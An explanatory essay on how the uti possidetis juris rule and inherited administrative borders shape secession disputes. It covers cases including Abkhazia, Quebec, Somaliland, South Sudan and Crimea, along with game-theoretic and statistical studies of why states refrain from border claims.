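The Soviet Union had more ranks of territorial unit than Yugoslavia. Hughes (2017), in *Federalism in Eastern Europe*, counts 15 union republics, 20 autonomous republics, eight autonomous regions and ten smaller autonomous areas by the late 1970s. Article 72 of the Soviet constitution gave only the union republics a right to secede. Of these 53 units, only the 15 union republics now have seats at the United Nations.

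Georgia was a Soviet union republic that contained Abkhazia, an autonomous republic, and South Ossetia, an autonomous region. Georgia holds that it inherited the union republic's 1991 border, which includes both. Abkhaz and South Ossetian leaders argue that Georgia left the Soviet Union without them, because a Soviet law of April 1990 let the autonomous units of a departing republic decide for themselves whether to stay. They appeal to the law of the old sovereign, as Spanish American republics did when they cited royal decrees. However, the republics that became independent in 1991 did not follow that law's procedure, and the union that the two regions might have stayed in ceased to exist by the end of that year.

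Abkhazia also appeals to an older date. It was a republic linked to Georgia by treaty from 1921 until 1931, when the Soviet leadership demoted it. In 1992 Georgia's rulers restored their 1921 constitution, and Abkhazia's parliament responded by restoring its own 1925 constitution, which predated the demotion.

Abkhaz and South Ossetian forces, with help from Russia, ended Georgian control over most of both territories in the early 1990s. Russia recognised both as states after its war with Georgia in August 2008, but only a handful of other governments did the same. Most still treat the border of the Soviet union republic as Georgia's frontier, although Georgia can't police all of it.

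Lundstedt (2020), in *From Kosovo to Crimea*, argues that governments misapplied uti possidetis in the early 1990s and so contributed directly to conflicts of this kind. In his view, they ignored the growth of the right to self-determination and the unusual design of socialist federations, which gave national groups homelands at several levels. He proposes a revised rule, "uti possidetis meritus", that would recognise more of the federations' internal borders. Mediators could use it to negotiate autonomy or power-sharing as well as independence.

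Extending the rule to lower-ranking units would help peoples whose units had ranked too low, but every internal boundary that becomes an international border creates new minorities inside it. In 1989 the Abkhaz made up about 18 per cent of Abkhazia's population and Georgians about 46 per cent. The war of 1992 and 1993 drove most of those Georgians out. A rule that covered Abkhazia would still need a reason not to cover the districts within it where Georgians were the majority.

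### If Canada is divisible

The same problem has arisen in Quebec, without a war. In the spring of 1992 five international lawyers, including Alain Pellet and Malcolm Shaw, advised the province on what its borders would be if it left Canada. Lalonde writes that they relied heavily on the Badinter Commission and concluded that Quebec would be legally entitled to its existing provincial boundaries.

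The five treated secession as a question of fact and did not claim that international law gave Quebec a right to leave. Canada's constitution would protect Quebec's boundary until independence, since nobody may change a province's limits without its legislature's consent, and international law would protect it afterwards. The English-speaking minority and the indigenous peoples would have rights inside Quebec but could not take territory out of it, which is roughly what the Commission had offered the Serbs of Croatia.

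Stéphane Dion, who joined the federal cabinet in 1996, gave the standard reply that if Canada is divisible, so is Quebec. Some opponents of independence argue that a departing Quebec should leave without most of its north, because the federal parliament added that land to the province in 1898 and 1912. Others appeal to the wishes of the inhabitants. In October 1995 the Cree of the north voted by 96 per cent to stay with Canada, days before Quebec's voters as a whole rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point.

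The critical date answers the historical argument, because a Quebec that became independent tomorrow would inherit its boundary as of that day, and the north has been inside it for more than a century. The Cree vote is harder to answer. If Quebecers may leave because a majority of them want to, the defenders of the provincial line have to explain why a majority in the province counts but a majority in the north doesn't. Uti possidetis assumes that the province is the right unit, so it doesn't supply that explanation.

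The rule also takes effect only at independence. If Canada let the south go but kept governing the north throughout, it could argue that the new state had never included the north. Lalonde regards the rule as "no more than a presumption" about where a new state's boundary lies, and one that nobody can impose before independence. She also thinks its legal status has been overstated. If the 1986 judgment covers only decolonisation, as the Commission's critics hold, it offers Quebec no support.

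The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1998 that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that a clear majority for independence on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. A federal statute of 2000 lists changes to the province's borders among the subjects of those negotiations. The existing provincial border would be the obvious starting point, but Canada has not promised that an independent Quebec would keep it.

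### Griffiths on administrative rank

Kosovo and Abkhazia might be exceptions, but the political scientist Ryan Griffiths has tested whether rank matters more generally. In *Between Dissolution and Blood* (2015), he used original data on 403 secessionist movements and on administrative units from 1816 to 2011. Governments often fight a secession because they fear that other regions will follow. Griffiths argues that administrative categories let a government limit this risk, since it can release every unit of one type and refuse all the others. He concludes that a region of a unique administrative type is much more likely to leave peacefully. Movements whose claims match no administrative region are the least likely to obtain consent.

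This helps to explain why governments sometimes give up valuable land and fight for poor land. *Who Counts?* (Griffiths 2017) contrasts Scotland, which Britain was prepared to lose in 2014, with Chechnya, a low-value region that Russia fought long wars to keep. No part of England was likely to follow Scotland, whereas Chechnya was one of many autonomous units inside Russia, and the others could have claimed whatever it won. Spain has the same difficulty with Catalonia, because no clear administrative difference separates it from the Basque Country.

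*Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, by Griffiths and Wasser, gives success rates for 315 movements between 1900 and 2006. To count, a movement had to last at least a week, include at least 100 people, claim at least 100 square kilometres, have a flag and declare independence. Success meant full independence within a year of the campaign's peak. The paper reports violent and nonviolent campaigns separately, and the table below combines them.

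| Where the movement was | Movements | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A top-level unit of an overseas empire, from 1960 onwards | 58 | 58 (100%) |
| Another overseas territory | 54 | 22 (41%) |
| A region adjoining the rest of the state | 203 | 35 (17%) |

The perfect score in the first row is less surprising given how Griffiths and Wasser defined the category. They based it on the United Nations' 1960 declaration that overseas colonies had a right to independence, which in practice applied to their top-level units. The row therefore measures how reliably governments honoured that decision. Buganda, a kingdom inside the British protectorate of Uganda, is in the second row because its claim did not match the colony's boundary. Malaya is there too because its claim succeeded before 1960.

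Rank also explains much of the result in the third row. Among nonviolent movements in undemocratic states, 16 of 54 succeeded, and 14 of those successes came from the Soviet Union in 1991, which had 14 union republics besides Russia. Without the Soviet cases, the success rate falls from 30 per cent to 5 per cent.

These figures can't isolate the effect of rank. Governments tend to give high rank to peoples who are already numerous and well organised, and who might have had better chances anyway. But Montenegro was a republic even though it had fewer inhabitants than Kosovo. It left its union with Serbia by an agreed referendum in 2006 and joined the United Nations within weeks.

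### Somaliland's five days

A dispute can remain even when everyone knows which colonial unit is in question, because the unit may have changed since. The British protectorate of Somaliland became independent on 26 June 1960 and united with the neighbouring Italian-administered territory on 1 July to form the Somali Republic. Somaliland declared that union over in May 1991, after Somalia's central government had collapsed.

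Somaliland's government holds that the inherited border is the British one as it stood on 26 June. On this view, Somaliland is returning to a border that was briefly international, not seceding. Somalia's government counts from 1 July, when the line between the two territories became an internal one. Both dates are independence days, so the definition of critical date doesn't settle which one applies.

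The OAU's pledge at Cairo to respect the borders that states had at independence does not clearly favour either. Somaliland can point out that it became independent as a separate state. But the only Somali state in the OAU in 1964 was the united republic. If the pledge protected members' territory as it then stood, as Judge Yusuf believes, it favours Somalia, even though Somalia objected to it.

Consent matters more here than the date. Two states may abolish the border between them, and if Somaliland validly did so in 1960, the old line was no longer an international border that it could inherit in 1991. Somaliland's supporters therefore dispute the union's validity. The two legislatures never approved the same text before the union took effect, and many northerners boycotted or opposed the 1961 referendum on the joint constitution. Aidied (2026), in *Somaliland UN Seat*, argues that the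 independence of 1960, the disputed union and the restoration of 1991 together justify a fresh legal review of Somaliland's status at the United Nations. The weakness of this argument is that the two territories did form one state for thirty years, and other governments and the UN accepted it.

Syria is a partial precedent for Somaliland. It merged with Egypt in 1958, left in 1961, and resumed its old borders and its UN seat. However, Syria had been a UN member for years before its merger, while Somaliland had been independent for less than a week before its own.

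An African Union mission that visited in 2005 considered Somaliland's case historically unique and thought that it need not encourage other secessions, but the Union took no step towards recognition. In December 2025 Israel became the first state to recognise Somaliland. The chairperson of the African Union Commission rejected the decision, called Somaliland an integral part of Somalia and cited the OAU's 1964 decision on inherited borders. allAfrica's *En marge de l'Assemblée générale de l'ONU, le travail de lobbying* (2026) reports that Somaliland sent an uninvited delegation to lobby on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In November the United States reaffirmed its recognition of Somalia's sovereignty, including over Somaliland, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

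Somaliland has governed itself for 35 years, but effective control has not been enough to secure recognition. The Rio Times' *Somaliland Explained 2026* (2026) draws attention to the port of Berbera and Washington's position, neither of which relates to June 1960. The lack of recognition has practical effects. A Somaliland representative told Griffiths in 2011 that the territory could not conduct transactions with foreign banks because nobody recognised its central bank.

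The British line also does not satisfy everyone inside it. Clans in the east, around the town of Las Anod, prefer to belong to Somalia, and in 2023 their fighters drove Somaliland's forces out of the town. Somaliland's government replies that the border of 26 June includes them.

### South Sudan and 1 January 1956

South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011, and Griffiths (2025) calls it the last state formed through secession. Under the usual rule, that day would be its critical date. But the 2005 peace agreement between Sudan's government and the southern rebels used 1 January 1956, the day Sudan became independent of Britain and Egypt. The border was to follow the northern limits of the three southern provinces as they stood on that date.

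The southerners had reason to prefer the 1956 boundaries to those of 2011, because governments in Khartoum had controlled the internal boundaries for most of the years in between. In 1960, Khartoum transferred Kafia Kingi, a mineral-rich district in the far west, from the south to Darfur. Under the 1956 line, the district belongs to South Sudan despite the transfer. The earlier date therefore prevented Khartoum from benefiting from boundary changes it had made.

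The 1956 line did not resolve the dispute over Abyei. It leaves the area in Sudan because British officials had transferred its nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms to the northern province of Kordofan in 1905. The negotiators agreed to make an exception and let the inhabitants vote on whether to join the south, but the two governments never agreed on who counted as an inhabitant, and the official vote did not take place. In 2009 a tribunal at The Hague redrew the area's boundaries and left the Heglig oilfield outside them. The ruling did not settle whether Heglig had been in the north or the south in 1956, and South Sudan's army briefly seized the town in 2012.

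Consent decided whether the south would become independent. Southerners voted almost unanimously for independence in January 2011, and Sudan was the first state to recognise the result. Griffiths describes this as removing the "home state veto", which the south managed after decades of fighting and partly with help from other governments. The agreed date gave both governments a common test for the border, but they still disagreed about what the 1956 records showed on several stretches, and Sudan kept control of Kafia Kingi after the separation.

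### Crimea and a decree of 1954

Crimea is an easy case if the critical date is independence, as it ordinarily is. It had belonged to the Ukrainian republic since the Soviet transfer of 1954, so Ukraine inherited it in 1991.

Russian officials have tried to reopen the matter by disputing the legality of the transfer. In 1992 Russia's parliament declared the 1954 decision void, and in March 2014 President Vladimir Putin said that it had violated the constitutional rules of the time. The word "juris" leaves room for this argument, because if a boundary counts only as it existed in law, an invalid decree would have left Crimea legally Russian in 1991, whoever administered it.

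The argument fails for two reasons. First, the Soviet authorities amended their constitution to reflect the transfer and applied the change for 37 years, so Soviet law put Crimea in Ukraine by 1991 even if the original decree was defective. Second, Russia accepted the border in a 1997 treaty of friendship and a 2003 border treaty, after which it could no longer rely on a flaw in the decree.

Crimea's regional parliament declared independence in March 2014, after Russian troops had seized the peninsula. It cited Kosovo and treated an autonomous unit as one that could leave. Russia recognised Crimea as a state one day and signed a treaty annexing it the next. The UN General Assembly rejected the change by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

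Lundstedt lists Crimea and Kosovo among the most prominent conflicts that the misapplied rule contributed to. The link is weaker for Crimea. Its status caused serious political quarrels in the 1990s, but it stayed at peace inside Ukraine for more than two decades, until the Russian army intervened.

### Picking from a short list

In each of these disputes, the rule leaves the parties and any mediator only a few possible borders to consider. A claimant needs a boundary that once existed in law, so it cannot propose a new line around an ethnic majority or along an easily defended river. In Kosovo the main candidates are the borders of the province and of the republic. For Somaliland they are the borders as they stood on 26 June and 1 July 1960.

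The rule does not rank the lines that remain. Sometimes the parties choose, as Sudan's negotiators did when they wrote a date into their agreement. Where they can't agree, other governments often choose for them. According to Griffiths, a new state needs nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council, with no veto from any of the five permanent members, and then two thirds of the General Assembly to join the United Nations. Russia can therefore keep Kosovo out, and the United States, Britain or France can do the same to Abkhazia, without having to show that their preferred unit or date is correct.

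The unit and the date can also be chosen by force, though less completely. Russia took Crimea and Abkhaz fighters held Abkhazia, but neither could get most governments to accept the result as an international border. Most governments recognize Abkhazia as part of Georgia, but Georgia does not control it. A border is most secure when it has both recognition and control. A government that wants a different outcome can try to change the unit or the date while still professing respect for inherited borders.

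## Shared vulnerability as a reason to accept inherited lines

According to the best-known explanation, rival governments accept borders that none of them drew because each has something to lose by reopening them. Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, made this case to the Security Council in February 2022, when Russia had just recognised breakaway regions of Ukraine. He said people with deep historical, cultural and linguistic ties live on both sides of every African border. If Africans had insisted at independence on states with a single ethnicity, race or religion, "we would still be waging bloody wars these many decades later".

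Kenya had itself faced such a claim from Somalia, which wanted Kenya's largely Somali north. Herbst (1989), in *The creation and maintenance of national boundaries in Africa*, notes that Kenya suggested ethnic Somalis could move to Somalia but insisted the land would stay Kenyan.

### One claim and the claims that follow

The political scientist William Zartman gave the argument its usual image, Pandora's box. He thought that fear of opening it had done more than anything else to deter African governments from trying to change borders. "If any one boundary is seriously questioned," he asked, "why not all the boundaries in Western Africa?" At Cairo in 1964, Sourou-Migan Apithy, the president of Dahomey (now Benin), warned of a "tidal wave of territorial claims" that would sweep away the Organization of African Unity (OAU).

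The argument runs as follows:

1. Every state could gain somewhere by moving a border, because some of its people, or land it once held, lie on the other side.
2. Every state could also lose somewhere, because at least one neighbour could make the same kind of claim against it.
3. One change would invite others.
4. Each government therefore leaves its neighbours' land alone, provided that they do the same.

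The first two premises describe mutual vulnerability, in which every party that could gain by reopening the lines could also lose by it. But the conclusion also requires each government to expect to lose more from the later claims than it would gain from its own, a premise that supporters of the argument often leave unstated.

Herbst gives a reason to think the third premise holds in Africa. Nearly everyone agrees that the continent's borders are arbitrary, yet most have barely moved since Europeans drew them in the late nineteenth century. He attributes their stability to how Africans were distributed across the land. Few clear natural or demographic frontiers separated one people from another, so any other map would have been artificial too. For example, extending Rwanda to include the Rwandans who live outside it would create new minorities inside Rwanda.

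A government that moved one border to unite a people therefore could not show where the changes should stop. Herbst compares this with nuclear strategy in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both avoided the first step towards nuclear war because neither could see a natural stopping point after it. He writes that "once African boundaries begin to change there would be an indefinite period of chaos".

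This explanation relies only on self-interest, so leaders need not think the borders just or feel bound by a legal rule. It also suggests why a government might follow uti possidetis juris even when it expects to win a particular dispute. Brisa, the invented state that has officials and perhaps the larger army in a disputed valley, might take the valley from Alta and then lose a richer district to a third neighbour.

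Leaders can also make this argument without following it. In September 2016 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that anyone who wanted to reconsider the results of the Second World War would also have to discuss Germany's former eastern lands and Lviv, which was once Polish, and he too spoke of Pandora's box. Russia had annexed Crimea two years earlier, and in 2022 it invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale.

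### Two states have no reason for restraint

Jamie Hintson and Kenneth Schultz (2026) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Closing Pandora's Box*, an article in *International Organization*. They begin with two states and the land between their capitals. In every period, either state can contest the border through war, a threat or a diplomatic quarrel. A contest moves the border to a point that reflects the two sides' bargaining strength, and both suffer losses, such as reduced trade or the expense of preparing for war or governing hostile land. For simplicity, they treat these losses as a permanent reduction in the land's value.

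If a contest would give Alta more land than it has now, it would give Brisa less. At most one of them can therefore gain from contesting the border. Hintson and Schultz call a state that would gain "dissatisfied".

If Alta is dissatisfied, it contests the border in the first period, because Brisa has nothing to threaten it with. Brisa can't gain by taking anything from Alta, and after one contest the border reflects the balance of strength, so neither side gains by reopening it. With only two states, the old border survives only if the side that could win would lose more by contesting it than the land is worth to that side.

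Neighbouring states sometimes claim land from each other along different stretches of their shared border. The model leaves this out because it treats each border as a single point on a line, so it probably understates how far two states can deter each other.

### Patience, gains and losses

With three or more states, a government that takes land from one neighbour may lose land to another. Hintson and Schultz ask whether the states could all follow a pattern in which no state contests a border unless another state already has. After any contest, every dissatisfied state presses its claims in the next period. The pattern can last only if no state would do better by breaking it.

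A state that breaks the rule will trigger every claim against itself however many claims it presses, so it does best to press all its profitable ones at once. Let G be its net gain per period, the value of the land it takes minus its costs. Let L be its loss per period once its neighbours respond, the value of the land they take plus its costs in those disputes.

The result also depends on the state's patience, δ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A benefit one period from now is worth δ times as much to the state as the same benefit today. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting today, is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ).

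By breaking the pattern, the state gets G from today onwards, worth G / (1 − δ). The losses start one period later, so they come to δL / (1 − δ). The state holds back if the losses are at least as large as the gains:

δL / (1 − δ) ≥ G / (1 − δ), and therefore δ ≥ G / L.

A state's threshold is thus its total net gain from challenging others divided by its total loss when others challenge it. The published formula subtracts the costs in the denominator when it should add them. This must be a slip, since both sides bear the costs of a contest in the model, and a state that loses a district bears those costs on top of the loss.

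Suppose that Alta, Brisa and a third state, Cala, form a triangle. Alta could take a district from Brisa, Brisa could take one from Cala, and Cala could take one from Alta. Each district is worth 3 a year, and each side in a dispute loses 1 a year. Every state would gain 3 − 1 = 2 from its own challenge and lose 3 + 1 = 4 from the challenge against it, so the threshold is 2 / 4 = 0.5. With the published minus sign, the loss would be 3 − 1 = 2 and the threshold would be 1, which no state could reach.

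Breaking the pattern brings Alta 2 this year, but from next year it gains 2 and loses 4, which leaves it 2 worse off each year. If Alta's δ is 0.6, those later losses are worth 3 today, so Alta would lose 1 overall and leaves Brisa alone. If its δ is 0.4, they are worth only about 1.3, so Alta takes the district.

Now suppose the district in Brisa is worth 6 to Alta, perhaps because its people are Altans, and the district Cala wants is worth only 2 to Alta. Everything else stays the same. Alta would then gain 5 and lose 3.

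| Case | State | Net gain from its challenge | Loss from its neighbour's challenge | Threshold | Yearly result if everyone challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | Alta, Brisa and Cala, each | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 worse off |
| Alta has more to gain | Alta | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 better off |
| Alta has more to gain | Brisa and Cala, each | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 worse off |

Alta now profits even after everyone else has retaliated, so its threshold is above 1 and no amount of patience would restrain it. Brisa and Cala still have thresholds of 0.5, but restraint no longer helps them. Brisa will lose its district to Alta whatever it does, so it may as well take the one it wants from Cala. Cala, which now expects to lose land to Brisa, has no reason to spare Alta.

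Hintson and Schultz show that states are not guaranteed to co-operate even if they all care a great deal about the future, as they would in many models of repeated dealings, because patience does not help when a state's gains exceed its losses. Restraint therefore requires that even the state that is hardest to deter would not gain more than it lost. A region with one strong state that wants more land, such as Europe with Germany before 1945, is unlikely to meet this condition.

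### Why the claims must form a cycle

Mutual restraint also requires the claims to contain a cycle, like the one that runs from Alta to Brisa to Cala and back to Alta. Any state with a profitable claim must fear losing land to a neighbour, or it would have no reason to hold back. That neighbour has a profitable claim too, so it must fear a claimant of its own. Because the number of states is finite, this chain of claimants must eventually return to a state already in it, which completes a cycle.

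Removing a grievance can make such a group less stable. If Brisa stopped wanting Cala's land, Cala would have nothing to fear and would take the district it wants from Alta. Alta would then gain nothing by sparing Brisa. In a triangle, peace is possible when no state is dissatisfied or when all three are, but not when only one or two are.

A state with claims and nothing to lose could not meet any threshold. Hintson and Schultz give the example of Somalia, which wanted the Somali-inhabited land of neighbours that had little reason to want Somali territory. In the model's terms, Ethiopia tried to give Somalia something to lose by threatening counterclaims at Addis Ababa, but the Somali government did not drop its claims.

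If every border in the world depended on every other, one such state would be enough to end restraint everywhere. Hintson and Schultz avoid this result by allowing for "islands of stability", groups of states that don't take land from one another, regardless of what happens elsewhere. Suppose a fourth state, Duna, takes land from a fifth. Alta, Brisa and Cala can still leave one another alone if all three believe that Duna's border is unrelated to theirs. If they expect the trouble to spread, each has reason to act before it loses land, which makes the trouble spread.

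Two borders are easier to treat as separate if they lie in different regions or have different histories. If a single agreement established both, a challenge to one looks more like a challenge to the other. Regional organisations can help by making clear which states belong to the group. On this account, most of West and Central Africa could stay calm while Somalia fought Ethiopia.

The idea makes the model more realistic, but it also weakens the third premise of the original argument. When Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, most African governments did not take the invasion as a signal to press their own claims. A leader who saw this might reasonably doubt that one more claim would spread conflict across the continent. Restraint requires governments to believe both that distant conflicts will not spread to them and that a conflict they start will spread.

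A chain also needs dissatisfied states to carry it on. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together*, considers whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's rise and American retrenchment could bring back frequent conquest. He weighs that danger against the fact that most of the world's borders have long been settled. A war elsewhere gives neighbours no reason to act if none of them wants to move a border.

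### An enforcer from outside

An outside power can prevent border changes even when the claims don't form a cycle. In the model, it can intervene to stop a challenger or reverse the challenger's gains, at some loss to itself. If it always intervenes, a dissatisfied state gains nothing by acting. If it fails to intervene even once, everyone expects it to stay away in future, and states press all the remaining claims in the next period.

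Intervening harms the enforcer too, so its threat to intervene is credible only if the wider conflict would harm it more. Hintson and Schultz express this as δθ > κ, where κ is the enforcer's loss from intervening and θ is the harm it would suffer if all the claims were raised. That harm might come from refugees, lost trade or openings for the enforcer's enemies. If each dispute would do it 2 units of harm and its δ is 0.5, it would accept a loss of up to 3 to prevent three disputes, but only up to 1 to prevent one. An outsider therefore has more reason to keep order in a region with many grievances than in a region with only one.

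The enforcer can also restrain a state that has nothing of its own to lose. The enforcer decides based on how many disputes would follow and how much they would hurt it, regardless of who is making claims against whom. President Joe Biden argued along these lines at the United Nations in September 2023, when he said that no nation's independence would be secure if others let Russia carve up Ukraine.

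### The same fear can start a rush

The model does not guarantee restraint, even when the numbers favour it. Restraint is then an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no state can do better by changing only its own conduct, but general conflict is always an equilibrium too. In the first example, if Alta expects its neighbours to press their claims this year, it will lose 4 whatever it does, but it can recover 2 by taking its district from Brisa. Brisa and Cala reason the same way, so all three end up 2 a year worse off, though each would have preferred to leave the borders alone.

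Fear that one border claim will set off others can therefore lead to peace or to a scramble for land, depending on what governments expect of one another. In the Middle East and North Africa, colonial borders divided Arab populations, and many states had both claims to make and territory to lose. Arab leaders responded by competing to be the champion of all Arabs. Some claimed whole neighbouring states, not just borderland.

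Hintson and Schultz think something similar could have happened in Africa if Kwame Nkrumah's plan for continental union had prevailed in the OAU, because leaders might then have competed to head the union. Herbst had thought the danger of changing borders was so obvious that African governments might have held back even without the OAU's endorsement. The model gives good reason to doubt this, since an obvious danger is compatible with both outcomes. A public pledge can help select one of them by letting each government know what to expect from the rest. The Cairo resolution did this and also set the date whose borders counted, although it is hard to measure how much it changed any government's plans.

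States must also be able to recognise a breach. A government that opens a customs house or sends in the police is doing ordinary work on its own side of the border, but challenging its neighbour if it does so on the other side. Where the line is unclear, as in the Agacher strip, the two sides may disagree about who broke the rule. Both could avoid this by staying out of the disputed land, but then neither would benefit from it, and peace would be worth less to both.

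### Claims from 1816 to 2001

Hintson and Schultz also tested whether vulnerable governments made fewer claims. They examined pairs of neighbouring states from 1816 to 2001 and recorded when one government publicly claimed part of the other's territory, leaving out claims to offshore islands and colonial possessions. They counted each pair twice, once with each state as the possible claimant. New claims appeared in only about 1 per cent of these cases a year, mostly early in the life of a border and often soon after independence.

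To test the theory, the researchers had to identify claims that governments could have made but had not. They used several signs, the simplest of which was a shared border. Another was ethnic kin, which they counted when a group with substantial power in one state's government also lived in the neighbouring state. A third was land that one state had lost to the other before or when the two became neighbours. Outside the Americas, kin or lost land in a neighbouring state nearly doubled the risk of a claim, which suggests that these signs do help identify potential claims.

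They then counted how many other neighbours could potentially claim territory from the would-be claimant. In a second version, they gave stronger neighbours more weight. They controlled for the two states' relative power, how industrialised they were, whether they were democracies and the age of the border. If the Pandora's box argument is right, a government with more potential claims against it should start fewer of its own.

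| Region | How often governments disputed borders | Did vulnerable states make fewer claims? | Pairs with a potential claimant in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Least of any region | Yes, on every measure | 26% |
| Asia | Third most | Yes, but only when the researchers weighted neighbours by power | 17% |
| Middle East and North Africa | Second most | No | 62% |
| Europe | Seldom, but only because of the years after 1947 | No | 54% |
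| South America | Over 80% of borders in the Americas as a whole | No | No comparable figure |

The cycle percentages are based on ethnic kin. They show how often the possible claimant in a pair at some time faced a potential claim, as part of a cycle, from another neighbour.

In sub-Saharan Africa, the average chance that one state would start a claim against a given neighbour was 0.6 per cent a year. Each additional neighbour lowered that chance by about 0.16 percentage points, roughly a quarter. An equally strong neighbour with ethnic kin in the possible claimant's territory lowered it by about 0.21 points, or a third. Excluding any single country does not overturn these results.

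In Asia, an additional neighbour of equal strength also lowered the chance of a claim by about a quarter. The result disappears when the researchers count neighbours regardless of strength, largely because of China. China has many neighbours and made claims against nearly all of them, but few were strong enough to threaten it.

Goemans and Schultz found an earlier sign of this effect in *The Politics of Territorial Claims* (2017), which studied why governments claim some segments of African borders and not others. African states were less likely to make claims when their own borders cut through many ethnic groups. Divided peoples also give a government a motive for claims, so without the fear of counterclaims, one would expect these states to make more of them.

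Something other than fear of counterclaims could explain these findings. African countries with many neighbours, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tend to be large and hard to govern, and a government that barely controls its own provinces may not want more territory. Hintson and Schultz's test doesn't directly measure how well a government controlled its territory, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

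The cycles also explain less than the model implies. In sub-Saharan Africa, the study finds only two claims by states that faced a potential claimant in a cycle at the time. Both concerned unclear river borders, one between Senegal and Mauritania and the other between Namibia and Botswana. The most active claimants, including Somalia, Ghana and Malawi, never belonged to a cycle. This fits the theory well, but cycles were so uncommon that the region would have had only about three more disputes if states in cycles had made claims as often as the others. The Middle East and Europe had far more cycles and showed no sign of deterrence.

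The researchers may have missed some cycles, since overlooking one potential claim would make a cycle look incomplete. But the African evidence still supports the loose version of the argument, that governments with more to lose make fewer claims, better than it supports the strict version, which involves a closed cycle of claimants.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that fear of general chaos restrained leaders. If it did, leaders should hold back more when their neighbours have many potential claims on one another. Hintson and Schultz mostly found the opposite, especially in the Middle East and in Europe before 1947. African governments seem to have responded to the risk of losing their own land, and there is little sign that the prospect of their neighbours fighting each other deterred anyone.

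In Europe, disputes fell sharply after the peace settlement of 1947, although states were about as vulnerable as before. Hintson and Schultz attribute the decline to pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union. An enforcer would produce this pattern under the model, because it restrains states whether or not they are vulnerable.

### Spanish America and Yugoslavia

The Spanish American republics also had neighbours on several sides and feared losing land to them, but this shared vulnerability did not stop them from making claims. For South America, Hintson and Schultz used Lee's data on colonial jurisdictions in place of data on kin and lost land, because the republics mostly fought over unclear Spanish lines. They still found no deterrent effect. A government that believed a valley was already its own did not think that claiming it would put other borders in question.

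But their test counts claims, and many claims never lead to fighting. Fear of a wider war could have limited the violence without reducing the number of claims. Hensel and colleagues found a lower risk of deadly conflict between former Spanish colonies, which would fit this explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

In Yugoslavia, the potential claims among the republics did not form the necessary cycle. Serbia's leaders wanted parts of Croatia and Bosnia, and Croatia's president also wanted part of Bosnia. Bosnia wanted nothing from either of them, so it had no claim it could threaten to press in return. Serbia did have districts where other peoples lived, most importantly Kosovo, which was mostly Albanian, but in 1991 Albania was far too weak to take it. Serbia's position was therefore close to Alta's in the second example, with much to gain and, it seemed at the time, little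 to lose.

Fear that one border change would lead to further claims affected Yugoslavia's borders mainly through the European Community governments that rejected the Dutch proposal. Those governments that had separatists at home had a direct interest in preventing the first change. The republics' leaders had no comparable reason to hold back, and those who wanted Bosnian land went to war for it.

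## Ready-made lines, weak governments and outside recognition

Fear of counterclaims helps explain why African governments left their neighbours' land alone. It is a poor explanation for South America and Yugoslavia, and it doesn't explain why governments that do negotiate a border so often choose an old line over a more convenient one. An inherited line may be the easiest to agree on. Many new governments may also have been too weak to want more land, and outsiders may have refused to recognise any other border.

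### A line both sides can already name

Suppose Alta and Brisa want to divide their valley without a war. Dozens of possible lines would leave both better off than fighting, but each government prefers a different one. If Brisa gives up one village, Alta may expect it to give up the next. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that bargainers in this position tend to settle on whatever stands out to both of them, because each can expect the other to expect it. An old provincial boundary stands out, even if it is unfair, because it is already on the maps and officials on both sides know it.

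Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, tested this idea on the new international borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They concluded that states drew new borders along older administrative lines rather than to unite nations or give armies defensible positions. Borders that followed old lines later had fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to become military confrontations.

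A supplement to Carter and Goemans's later article, *International Trade and Coordination* (2017), gives figures for 53 secessions. Forty followed an old line: 27 of the 35 peaceful secessions and 13 of the 18 violent ones. If armies usually decided where new states ended, the violent secessions should have matched old lines much less often. But 18 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of war.

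Existing states that transfer land to one another follow old lines less often. Only about two fifths of the roughly 200 peaceful transfers listed in the supplement follow one. Part of the gap comes from the coding, because Carter and Goemans recorded "no" whenever they found no evidence either way. Many transfers were also small swaps of land along a border, where nobody would expect an old line to run.

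Colombia's gain from Venezuela in 1922 is coded as not following an old line, although it came from the Swiss arbitration that produced the best-known statement of uti possidetis juris. The exchanges between El Salvador and Honduras in 1992 are coded the same way, although the judges had been looking for the boundary between two Spanish provinces. The figures therefore measure where borders ended up, not how often governments or judges tried to apply the rule.

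Carter and Goemans also used trade to test whether old lines are easier to live with, since merchants and customs officers who already know a line do not have to learn where one set of rules stops and another begins. Trade between the two countries grew over the years after violent transfers along old lines, but not after violent transfers along new ones. Secessions showed a similar difference, but it only just meets a loose standard of statistical significance and disappears when the researchers separate violent secessions from peaceful ones.

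None of this proves that familiarity makes a line stable. Negotiators may keep an old line where it suits the people on both sides and abandon it where they expect trouble. The line may also follow a river or the edge of a former kingdom, which could make it a good border even if everyone had forgotten the province it once bounded. And a familiar line can help governments settle a border dispute only if they want to settle it. Slobodan Milošević knew where Croatia's border was but wanted a different one.

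### Old boundaries as grounds for new claims

An old boundary can also give a government something to claim. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, found that in Europe historical boundaries made later territorial claims more likely. The reason resembles Schelling's. If a government demands everything up to the frontier of 1772, its neighbour has more reason to believe that no further demand will follow than if it demands another forty kilometres, because the old frontier is a recognisable limit.

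Old lines can therefore calm a border or unsettle it, depending largely on how many there are. In South America, Lee found that overlapping Spanish jurisdictions more than doubled the chance of a dispute. Russian officials have similarly used Crimea's status before 1954 to dispute a border. A legal rule has an advantage over familiarity here, because people may remember several old frontiers, but uti possidetis juris recognizes only the one in force on a critical date. The advantage is smaller when the parties can't agree on the date, as in Somaliland.

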